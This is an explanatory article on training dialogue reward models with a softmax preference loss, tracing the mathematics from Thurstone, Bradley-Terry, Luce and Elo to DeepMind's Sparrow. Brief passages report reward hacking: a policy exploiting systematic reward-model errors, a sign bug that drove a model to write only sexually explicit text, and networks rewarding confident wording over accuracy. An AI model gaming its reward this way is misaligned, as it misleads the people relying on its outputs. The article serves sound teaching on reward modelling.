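# Training a reward model to score dialogue responses on an Elo scale with a softmax preference loss

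## What the reward model is for and what raters are asked

A reward model is a neural network that takes a dialogue and a candidate reply and returns a single score for the reply. Developers train it to give higher scores to the replies people prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgments while improving a chatbot. Raters see several replies to the same dialogue and pick the best one, without giving any of them a numerical score. The model's scores still end up on a scale much like chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

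One well-documented case is Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, presented in September 2022. Sparrow answers questions and can search the internet for evidence to show beside its answers. It was never a product. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes it as a "research model and proof of concept", and DeepMind safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that it was not ready for deployment.

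### No program computes a good reply

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In chess, a few lines of code can distinguish a win from a loss, but nobody can write such code for a helpful reply. If a child asks why the sky is blue, a program can check that the reply is short and contains the word "scattering", but a reply can pass both checks and still be wrong or too advanced for the child. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), the paper that introduced Sparrow, gives this lack of a programmable objective as its reason for using human judgement.

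Programs that grade text can disagree badly with people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues compared a summarization model trained on human choices with one trained to imitate reference summaries. The model trained on human choices scored worse on ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, but human labelers preferred its summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. The labelers' judgments were imperfect too. The model they preferred mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

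Dialogue is harder still because, as Ziegler and colleagues remark, its goal is difficult to define without the human participant. But people can recognise a good result even when they can neither define it nor produce it themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train a simulated robot to do backflips. They compared about 900 pairs of short video clips in less than an hour, choosing the clip that looked better each time, and wrote no reward function for the backflip.

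### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The general method has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps:

1. Collect judgements. A language model produces replies, and people evaluate them.
2. Fit a reward model. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts a network until its outputs match the judgements as closely as possible.
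3. Optimise the replies. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

Training uses a reward model because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a task, while their reinforcement learning used two million generated texts. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward model cut human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand. However, the language model then trains against the reward model's scores rather than human judgments, so it can learn to exploit any systematic mistake in those scores.

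DeepMind trained Sparrow in a loop. Raters judged replies from the current models, DeepMind added their judgements to the reward models' training data, and the reward models helped to produce a better agent, whose replies went back to the raters. Glaese and colleagues trained two types of reward model. The rule reward model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken one of its rules, such as the rule against offering financial advice, and it learned from conversations in which raters tried to provoke a violation. The preference reward model learned from raters' choices of the best reply, and its outputs behave like Elo ratings.

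### What a Sparrow rater did

A rater saw an unfinished dialogue (the context) and typically between two and five candidate replies, and picked the best one. The candidates came from different models or were different random samples from the same model. The chosen reply then became part of the dialogue, a model generated candidates for the next turn, and the rater chose again. A context, its candidate replies and the rater's choice together make up one comparison, so a single conversation could yield several.

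A model also wrote the user's side of the conversation, and raters chose the best user line just as they chose the best answer. Glaese and colleagues contrast this with an assistant from Anthropic, where people wrote the user turns themselves and chose only between the assistant's replies.

When candidates could include evidence from the web, raters answered some questions before choosing a reply. They first said whether the AI should search the internet at this point. They then said whether each reply was plausible and whether its evidence supported it or, if it had no evidence, whether facts from the internet could support it. In the standard four-reply version, two candidates came with search results and two without. The final choice therefore reflected when an answer should include evidence, as well as which answer was better written. Raters could also mark every candidate as bad, and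 in some of the data collections they could declare a tie.

DeepMind's raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They practised on 5 to 10 tasks that the researchers had written, and after each one they saw the expert's choice and an explanation. The researchers kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Agreement was still modest. When several raters saw the same three replies, they agreed on the best one 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 33% for random picking. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.44.

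Other projects had similar trouble. Labelers for Ziegler and colleagues chose among four texts and agreed 38% of the time on the most positive continuation of a story and 46% of the time on the best summary, compared with 25% for random picking. Two of the researchers, who presumably understood the task and cared about it, agreed only a little over 60% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement. One reply may be more accurate and another easier to read, and a rater then has to weigh accuracy against readability. A reward model cannot predict every choice correctly, which is a good reason to have it predict probabilities.

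### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

Raters could instead give each reply a mark from 1 to 10, and the reward model could learn to predict the mark directly. Ziegler and colleagues tried this seemingly simpler method in an early version but gave it up. Good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one labeler's marks into another's. Many marks bunched on a few values, such as 7 and 8, and a lazy worker could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. The marks also drifted during training because labelers adjusted their standards as the model's texts changed.

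The drift points to a deeper problem, which is that a mark always depends on the rater's unstated idea of an ordinary reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this point about absolute feedback in general. In a comparison, the researcher controls the baseline because the rival reply is on the screen. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people found it hard to make consistent fine-grained distinctions with absolute numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. They give no figures for the difference. They showed four options at once so that the labeler had to read the context only once.

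Christiano and colleagues also found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They then tested both kinds of data without human raters, using a program that knew the true reward to supply either comparisons or exact totals. On simulated robots, the reward model did much better with comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in size that predicting them was a hard regression problem. On Atari games, where the researchers had already clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of data was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore make the reward model easier to fit as well as making the rater's job easier, though not on every task.

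Choosing the best of four replies doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers it. The choice carries at most two bits of information, while marking each reply out of ten could provide about thirteen bits in total. Casper and colleagues give an example where this matters. Option A is always worth 1 to the rater. Option B is worth 10, but the rater notices its value in only 40% of cases and values it at 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average by the rater's own valuations, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.

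Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only which reply won is guaranteed to find the model people would like best overall. Correcting a dangerous medical error and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win, so when a model cannot improve on everything at once, wins alone are not enough to determine which correction to prioritize. Whitfill and Slocum still show people two replies rather than returning to scores, but they ask how much money the better one would be worth to them. The amounts were hypothetical. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and labelers informally reported that these took about 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons.

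The claim that marks are hard to give also has an exception. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a user study in which people rated recorded clips of behaviour in continuous-control tasks, such as controlling simulated robots, and generally did not find it difficult. Judging prose is a quite different task, however, and marks that are easy to give are not necessarily consistent. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators marked text replies from 1 to 7, seeing them singly in one condition and in pairs in another. The two sets of marks ordered the replies differently in 58% of 500 cases. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they can see a rival reply. If so, a comparison does more than record an opinion the rater already had, and the choice of question partly determines what the reward model will learn.

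Comparisons still seem like the natural data for picking the best of several replies to one user, because the rater makes the same choice as the system. The lack of information about how strongly raters prefer one reply to another should matter more in reinforcement learning, where improving replies to one kind of question can make replies to another kind worse.

### Scores, odds and probabilities

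Glaese and colleagues' preference reward model predicts an Elo score for each response, such that the softmax over the scores gives the probability of each choice.

If raters choose the first of two replies 75% of the time, the odds in its favour are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. A reply chosen half the time has log-odds of 0, and one chosen less than half the time has negative log-odds.

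The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−d)), converts log-odds d back to a probability. It turns 1.1 back into 0.75. In the preference reward model, d is the difference between two scores. If one reply scores 1.1 and the other scores 0, the model predicts that three raters in four will choose the first.

With more than two replies, a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. If a third reply, also with a score of 0, is added to the other two, the exponentials are about 3, 1 and 1, which gives a total of 5 and predicted probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The first reply is still three times as likely to be chosen as the second.

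Cross-entropy measures how badly such a prediction fits what happened. When the rater picks a single reply, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that reply. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.60, about 0.51, if the rater picks the first reply, and −ln 0.20, about 1.61, if the rater picks one of the others. The softmax preference loss is this cross-entropy written in terms of the scores, and training adjusts the network to lower its average over all the comparisons.

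The example doesn't show where its scores come from, and scores of 101.1, 100 and 100 would have given the same three probabilities and penalties. A rater's choice shows only that the rater preferred one reply to certain others on one occasion, but reinforcement learning needs a number for a reply on its own. The difficulty is turning relative choices into one number per reply.

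## From chess ratings to choice models: Bradley-Terry, Elo, Luce and Plackett

Between 1927 and 1978, psychologists and chess players worked out most of the mathematics behind Sparrow's preference reward model because they needed to turn choices into numbers. They began with choices between two things and later covered choices among several.

### Measuring by comparison

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. People judge these qualities inconsistently and may prefer one specimen today and the other tomorrow. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone based his measurement on this inconsistency. He assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at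 that moment. A specimen that is slightly better on average will win slightly more than half of its comparisons, and a much better one will win nearly all of them, so the proportion of wins shows how far apart the two specimens are.

Converting a proportion into a distance requires some assumption about the fluctuations. In his simplest version, Case V, Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation for every specimen. A specimen that wins 75% of the time is then about 0.95 standard deviations better than its rival. Thurstone called the scale an "artificial construct" and suggested trying other distributions too. He also extended the method to groups in which each person judges a pair only once. He thought this was safe unless prejudices had "split" the group "in some curious way". Sparrow's raters are a group of this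 kind, so the fluctuations in their choices include disagreements between raters as well as one rater's changes of mind.

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, came to the problem from chess. Organisers usually had every player meet every other player the same number of times and then ranked them by wins, as he notes at the start of *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (1928, English translation 2001). But a count of wins is unfair if some players have faced weaker opponents than others. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and assumed that player A beats player B with probability

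u_A / (u_A + u_B)

In Zermelo's model, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Zermelo estimated players' strengths by finding the values that made the actual results most probable, a procedure now known as maximum likelihood, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924.

The statistician Mark Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo asserted the formula without arguing for it. Emanuel Lasker, the former world champion who had won the New York tournament, wrote to Zermelo in appreciation, but the paper had little influence at first. Glickman found no citation of it in the literature on paired comparisons before 1955.

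### Bradley and Terry's taste tests

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, and it is now usually named after them. They were interested in food tasting. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) explains that tasters tire quickly and judge better with few samples, so it makes sense to serve two at a time and ask which is better. In one small example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs fed three different diets. The first taster preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second taster preferred it in 7 of 10. Fitting the model to each taster separately gave that diet 0.05 of the total strength for the first and 0.53 for the second. Pooling their choices gave 0.25, which fits neither taster well.

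Bradley and Terry added statistical tests to the formula, such as a test of whether the items differ at all. They also recommended working with the logarithms of the strengths, because these "occur on a linear scale", in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes. If r is the natural logarithm of u, then u = exp(r), and the probability that A beats B becomes

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

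The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, so this is the Bradley-Terry model in the form that reward models use. Equal score differences give equal odds anywhere on the scale.

The model can also predict preferences between items that nobody has compared. Bradley describes a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which the third and fourth versions were never compared with each other. Their fitted strengths were 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would choose the third version over the fourth about 62% of the time. This prediction is based entirely on comparisons with the other two versions. Bradley checked the fit for the pairs that were compared and found no reason to doubt the model. In his experience, it usually fitted data on food and consumer products well, and when it didn't, one or more items often had some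 characteristic that the others lacked.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, usually differs very little from Bradley-Terry in practice once both are fitted. The logistic function is therefore mostly a matter of convenience for choices between two replies. The assumptions matter more when there are three or more.

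### Luce's axiom and the softmax

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices from menus of any size. If a person chooses from a full menu T, and someone then removes options to leave a smaller menu S, the probability of choosing option i becomes

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S)

Removing an option raises the probabilities of the others by the same factor. In the earlier example of 60%, 20% and 20%, removing one of the weaker replies should leave the other two at 75% and 25%, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can fail when one reply nearly duplicates another.

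The softmax follows from constant odds in a few lines. Choose any reply as a reference and let v_i be the odds of choosing reply i rather than the reference. By the axiom, v_i is the same whatever else is on the screen. The probability of choosing reply i is therefore v_i times the probability of choosing the reference. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of the reference is 1 divided by the sum of the v's, and

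P(i) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all the replies)

Every v_i is positive, so it can be written as exp(r_i), where the score r_i is its natural logarithm. This substitution turns the formula into the softmax, and with only two replies it becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The reference has a score of 0 because its odds against itself are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Choosing a different reference would add the same amount to every score, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

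Luce's argument for the axiom was modest. He thought that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then choosing from what remains. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he argued that these stages don't affect the result of a simple decision but are likely to affect that of a complex one. It isn't clear whether the decision was simple or complex for a Sparrow rater, who had to judge whether an internet search was needed before choosing a reply.

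### The same formula from noisy impressions

The second derivation starts from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions and changes only their distribution. Suppose the rater's impression of reply i is its score r_i plus random noise, drawn separately for each reply, and the rater picks the reply with the strongest impression. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, where the probability of a value of x or less is exp(−exp(−x)). Its curve is bell-shaped, with a longer tail towards high values.

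To find the probability that reply i wins:

1. Suppose the impression of reply i has the value u. A rival j falls below u with probability exp(−exp(−(u − r_j))).
2. The density of reply i's impression at u is exp(−(u − r_i)) × exp(−exp(−(u − r_i))).
3. Multiply this density by the probabilities that all the rivals fall below u. The product simplifies to exp(r_i) × exp(−u) × exp(−Z exp(−u)), where Z is the sum of exp(r_j) over all the replies, including i.
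4. Add up the result over every possible u. With the substitution t = exp(−u), this is exp(r_i) times the integral of exp(−Zt) from 0 to infinity, and that integral equals 1/Z.

The answer is exp(r_i)/Z, the softmax again. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the discovery to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made noisy utilities a standard tool for studying choices such as how people travel to work.

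There is some motivation for assuming a Gumbel distribution beyond convenience. Suppose each impression combines many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the result tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus decides the impression, the result tends towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimuli. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this argument to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. The argument doesn't settle the empirical question of whether raters of chatbot replies respond to an average or to the most striking feature.

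Yellott also proved that pairwise comparisons cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel, because some other distributions make exactly the same predictions for every pair. Once people also choose among three options, only Gumbel noise agrees with Luce's axiom. A softmax over four replies therefore assumes more about raters than the Bradley-Terry model does for two, despite the similar formulas.

Yellott gives the example of a person who can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and is then offered ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the overall chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that among Thurstone-type models, in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the model with Gumbel noise guarantees this.

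The noise also sets the unit of the scale. If raters became twice as erratic but the replies stayed the same, the best-fitting scores would be half as far apart. A gap between two scores measures the difference in quality relative to the raters' inconsistency, so a small gap can mean that the replies are similar in quality or that raters disagree about what makes a reply good.

### Plackett's extension to rankings

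Luce's formula gives the probability of a single choice. In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett used the same kind of formula to model a whole ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on until none are left. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If three replies have exponentiated scores of 3, 1 and 1, the first reply comes top with probability 3/5. The second then beats the third with probability 1/2, so the full ranking has probability 3/10.

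*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this Plackett-Luce model to K language model replies to one prompt. Its formula for a full ranking has one softmax factor for each position, and with two replies it reduces to Bradley-Terry. Sparrow's raters normally picked the best reply without ranking the others, so only the first factor applies to its preference data.

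### Elo points and natural-log scores

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which introduced it in 1960. The World Chess Federation followed in 1970, and Elo described the method in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). Glickman traces the basis of the system to Zermelo's model, though Elo didn't cite Zermelo and may not have known his paper. Elo originally assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, as Thurstone had done with impressions. The American federation later switched to a logistic curve because it fitted the results better, especially those of weaker players.

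In the logistic version, and leaving draws aside, a player with rating R_A beats a player with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. The base is 10 rather than e, and the divisor is 400, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. A 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning, close to the 75% that Elo intended. The base and divisor are conventions. Doubling every rating and changing the divisor to 800 would not change any predictions.

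Because 10 equals exp(ln 10), a lead of D Elo points is the same as a gap of D × ln 10/400 in natural-log scores. One unit of score is therefore worth 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points. If one reply scores 1.3 and another scores 0.5, the gap of 0.8 is about 139 Elo points, and the logistic function of 0.8 gives the first reply a 69% chance of being preferred.

| Gap in natural-log score | Gap in Elo points | Chance that the higher-scoring reply wins |
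|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 139 | 69% |
| 1.1 | 191 | 75% |
| 2.3 | 400 | 91% |
| 4.6 | 800 | 99% |

Sparrow's "Elo" scores enter the softmax directly, without the base of 10 or the divisor used in chess ratings, so they are on a natural-log scale. If they were mistakenly read as chess points, a gap of 0.8 would mean only a 50.1% chance of winning.

### Elo's update as a step of gradient descent

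After a game, a player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K-factor × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the predicted probability of winning. The K-factor sets the size of the adjustment and is unrelated to the number of replies K. A player rated 139 points above an opponent has a predicted probability of winning of 0.69. With a K-factor of 32, that player gains 32 × (1 − 0.69), or about 10 points, after a win and drops 32 × 0.69, or about 22 points, after a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

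Gradient descent on the logistic loss, applied one game at a time, gives the same rule. Let p be the predicted probability that player A wins. The loss is −ln p after a win and −ln(1 − p) after a defeat. Its derivative with respect to A's score is p − 1 after a win and p after a defeat, which is the expected result minus the actual one. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative times a chosen step size, so A's score changes by the step size times (result − expected result), as in Elo's rule. Dividing the K-factor by 173.7 converts it to natural-log units, so a K-factor of 32 is a step size of about 0.184.

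Elo's method differs from Bradley and Terry's mainly in how it uses results. Bradley and Terry's method estimates all the strengths together by maximum likelihood, using the whole record. Elo's method updates the current ratings with the latest result, so earlier games count only through their effect on those ratings. The final ratings therefore depend somewhat on the order of the games, and recent games count for more. This suits chess, where players improve and decline. In 1960, it also helped that the updates could be calculated by hand.

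### A reply has no playing record

A chess federation can store a rating for each player and revise it after every game, but a reply usually appears in only one comparison. If a program stored a separate score for each reply, most winning replies would have no finite best-fitting score. Zermelo had already studied this problem, which arises for any player who has won every game, because a higher score always makes that record slightly more probable. Replies in different dialogues have also never been compared, directly or through common opponents, so nothing would connect their scores. A newly written reply would have no score, and new replies are the ones a chatbot needs to judge.

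The solution is to calculate the score from the reply itself. Statisticians had already done this with simpler items. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model*, A. Springall studied a version in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of its measured features. For a soup, the features might be the amounts of salt and sugar. Taste comparisons are then used to estimate a few weights instead of a strength for every soup, and the weights can be used to score a recipe that nobody has tasted.

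A reward model does the same with text. In the theoretical analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the score is a weighted sum of features, which would usually come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. They keep the features fixed to make the mathematics manageable, but note that OpenAI's InstructGPT could continue training the network that produces them. In either case, the error after a comparison is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, as in Elo's update, but it changes the model's weights rather than a stored rating. If a rater prefers a reply that cites its source, the adjustment may also raise the scores of thousands of other replies that cite theirs.

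A chess player's rating after 500 games summarises 500 results for that player, whereas a reply's score is usually a prediction about a text that no rater has compared with anything. The score's accuracy depends on how well the network generalises from other replies. More comparisons will reduce random error, but they won't correct a network that has learned to reward confident wording in place of accuracy if the raters make the same mistake.

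### Rating a model and scoring a reply

LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, rates whole models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The chess analogy is much closer here, since each model is compared thousands of times and has a stored rating. The site used Elo updates when it started in 2023, but in December of that year its operators switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. A fixed version of a model doesn't improve over time, so recent votes don't need to count for more. The site kept the chess-style scale, and people still call a model's rating its Elo.

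A leaderboard rating measures how often one model's answers beat another's over the mix of prompts that visitors submit. It doesn't show which of two particular answers is better, and it can't be found by averaging the scores of a model's replies. Suppose model X's replies score 3 points higher than model Y's on programming questions and 2 points lower on poems, with equal numbers of each. X wins 95% of the programming comparisons and 12% of the poetry ones, or about 54% overall, which is a lead of 25 Elo points. The average score gap is 0.5 points, equivalent to 87 Elo points, which would imply a 62% win rate. The results differ because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps, so a wide margin on programming questions raises X's win rate only slightly more than a moderate one would.

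## The softmax preference loss, step by step

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and a rater sees four candidate replies:

- A: "About six minutes for a soft yolk, or ten for a hard one."
- B: "Six to ten minutes."
- C: "Until it's done."
- D: "Eggs are a good source of protein."

The rater picks A, and training uses this choice to adjust the network that scores the replies.

### From text to a score

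A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an embedding. It normally uses the final embedding to predict the next token. In a reward model, a single linear layer takes the place of that prediction. It multiplies each number in the embedding h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant c:

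r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Its embeddings have 1,280 numbers each, so the new layer is tiny by comparison. The layer's weights start out random, while the rest of the network starts with the weights it learned from predicting text. Sparrow's preference reward model also computes its score with one linear layer.

The layer uses the last token's embedding because, in these models, a token's embedding can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last one reflects the whole dialogue and reply. Programs often process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, so the sample code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the last real token instead of the last position.

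The network takes the context and the reply as one continuous text, as ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* notes in its reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code. With four replies, the network processes four texts separately: the egg question followed by A, the same question followed by B, and so on. The wording of B therefore cannot affect the score of A, and a trained reward model can also score a single reply on its own.

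### From scores to a loss

Suppose the network gives A, B, C and D scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.3. Their exponentials are 3.320, 1.492, 0.741 and 0.273, which add up to about 5.83. Dividing each exponential by the total gives predicted probabilities of 0.570, 0.256, 0.127 and 0.047.

If b is the reply that the rater chose, the loss is

loss = −ln p_b = −r_b + ln(sum of exp(r_j) over all the replies)

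The rater chose A, so the loss is −ln 0.570, or 0.562. If the rater had chosen D, the loss would have been 3.06. A model that gave all four replies the same score would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, whichever reply the rater chose.

The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, which Zermelo applied to chess tournaments. If raters choose independently, the probability of all their choices is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and negating the sum gives a loss that is lowest where the likelihood is highest.

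Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the chosen replies is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. Suppose many raters chose among the four egg replies in exactly the proportions that the model predicted. The average log-probability would already be at its highest, because the predictions match the raters' proportions. But the average probability would be highest if the model gave A, the most popular reply, a probability of 1. A score gap therefore has its Elo meaning only if the model is trained on the log-probability.

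In this example, the lowest possible average loss is about 1.07, reached when the scores match the raters perfectly. Equal scores give 1.39, so even a perfect match lowers the loss by only about 0.32. The minimum depends on how much the raters disagree, so loss values from two datasets are hard to compare.

### A missing minus sign

The formulas in the two main papers lack the minus sign. Ziegler and colleagues define the loss as the average logarithm of the chosen reply's probability, and Glaese and colleagues give the same expression in their appendix. In the egg example, the printed formula gives −0.562. It would fall to −4.6 if the probability of A dropped to 0.01, so minimising the formula as printed would train the model to give the chosen replies lower and lower scores.

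The slip is easier to spot in Sparrow's formula, which adds the expression to two terms that training should minimise: a loss for classifying whether evidence supports a reply, and the centering penalty that keeps scores near zero. The mistake is almost certainly only in the notation. A reward model trained with the wrong sign would give higher scores to the replies that raters rejected, yet both papers report that people preferred the resulting systems to the baselines.

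Lambert includes the minus sign, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) mistakenly omit it from the two-reply version of the loss in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* and then apply gradient descent. Another loss in the same paper has the correct sign.

A sign error in working code can be much worse. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive text, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the text stayed fluent. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

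### How the gradient moves the scores

The gradient shows how much the loss would change if each score rose slightly. In the formula −r_b + ln(sum of exp(r_j)), the first term contributes −1 for the chosen reply and 0 for the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to r_i is exp(r_i) divided by the sum, which is simply p_i. The gradient is therefore

p_b − 1 for the chosen reply

p_i for every other reply

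| Reply | Score | Probability | Gradient if the rater chooses A | Gradient if the rater chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.570 | −0.430 | 0.570 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| D | −1.3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | −0.953 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so choosing A raises A's score and lowers the rest. If training could change the scores directly, a step of size 1 would move them to 1.63, 0.14, −0.43 and −1.35. The probability of A would rise from 0.570 to 0.712, and the loss would fall from 0.562 to 0.340. This is Elo's update with four players instead of two, since each score moves by the actual result minus the predicted one.

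B is the highest-scoring rival and receives about 60% of the downward push on the rivals' scores, compared with 30% for C and 11% for D. The rivals affect the loss only through the sum of exponentials, and B contributes more to that sum than C or D does. Lowering B's score by 0.1 reduces the sum by 0.142, while lowering D's score by the same amount reduces it by only 0.026. Most of the correction therefore goes to the comparison with the least certain prediction. The model already assigned the protein remark a low probability of beating A, but it had more room to improve at predicting whether raters prefer a full answer to a terse one.

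Under Luce's axiom, the 60%, 30% and 11% are also the probabilities that B, C and D would be chosen if A were not on the screen. Each response's score falls in proportion to its chance of winning without A.

Surprising choices cause larger corrections. If the rater had picked D, its score would have risen by 0.953 at the same step size, more than twice A's gain. If training had maximised the raw probability instead of its logarithm, D would have gained only 0.045, because that objective is almost flat where the model is confidently wrong. The logarithm keeps the gradient large there, so the model can learn from its worst predictions. It also gives careless clicks more influence than sensible ones, although the gradient on any score from a single comparison never exceeds 1.

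When many raters judge the same comparison, the average gradient for a reply is its predicted probability minus the fraction of raters who chose it. This average is zero when the two are equal, so raters who prefer B limit how far raters who prefer A can raise A's score.

In practice, training cannot change the scores directly. It changes the network's weights, and the scores change as a result. If h_A is the embedding for A, and so on, plain gradient descent changes the weights in the last layer by the step size times

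0.430 h_A − 0.256 h_B − 0.127 h_C − 0.047 h_D

The four coefficients add up to zero, so anything the four embeddings share cancels out of the update, such as any amount that the egg question adds equally to all four. The constant c doesn't change, because it adds the same amount to every score. The loss trains the network on how replies to the same context differ, but it doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, which is why Sparrow needs a centering penalty. The same errors also propagate back through the earlier trainable layers and change how the network represents the text.

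### Ties

If a rater picks a winner, that reply gets a target probability of 1 and every other reply gets 0. When a Sparrow rater declared a tie, Glaese and colleagues gave each of the K replies a target of 1/K. The loss is then the average of −ln p_i over the replies, and the gradient for each reply is p_i − 1/K.

If the rater had judged the four egg replies equally good, the gradients would have been 0.320 for A, 0.006 for B, −0.123 for C and −0.203 for D. Training would lower A's score, leave B's almost unchanged and raise C's and D's. The loss would be lowest when all four scores were equal, but its minimum would be ln 4, not zero.

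A tie pulls scores together but doesn't determine how high they should be. A tie among four excellent replies has the same effect as a tie among four useless ones. Raters therefore had to mark every candidate as bad to show that all were poor. When they did, DeepMind added a phantom option with a score of 0 so that training could push the real scores below it.

A tie also has the same average gradient as four separate ratings in which each reply wins once, so equal scores can mean either that raters were indifferent or that they disagreed.

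Discarding ties would exaggerate small differences. Suppose 30% of raters prefer one reply, 10% prefer the other and 60% call it a tie. Without the ties, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting score gap is 1.1. The uniform target splits the ties equally, so the odds are 60 to 40 and the gap is 0.4. The smaller gap seems to better reflect the views of raters, most of whom saw no difference, but it no longer matches the odds among those who chose a reply.

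### Ziegler and colleagues' experiment

Ziegler and colleagues appear to have been the first to use this loss with a large pretrained language model. They acknowledge that Böhm and colleagues were learning a reward function for summaries from human evaluations at the same time, and others had already learned rewards for dialogue.

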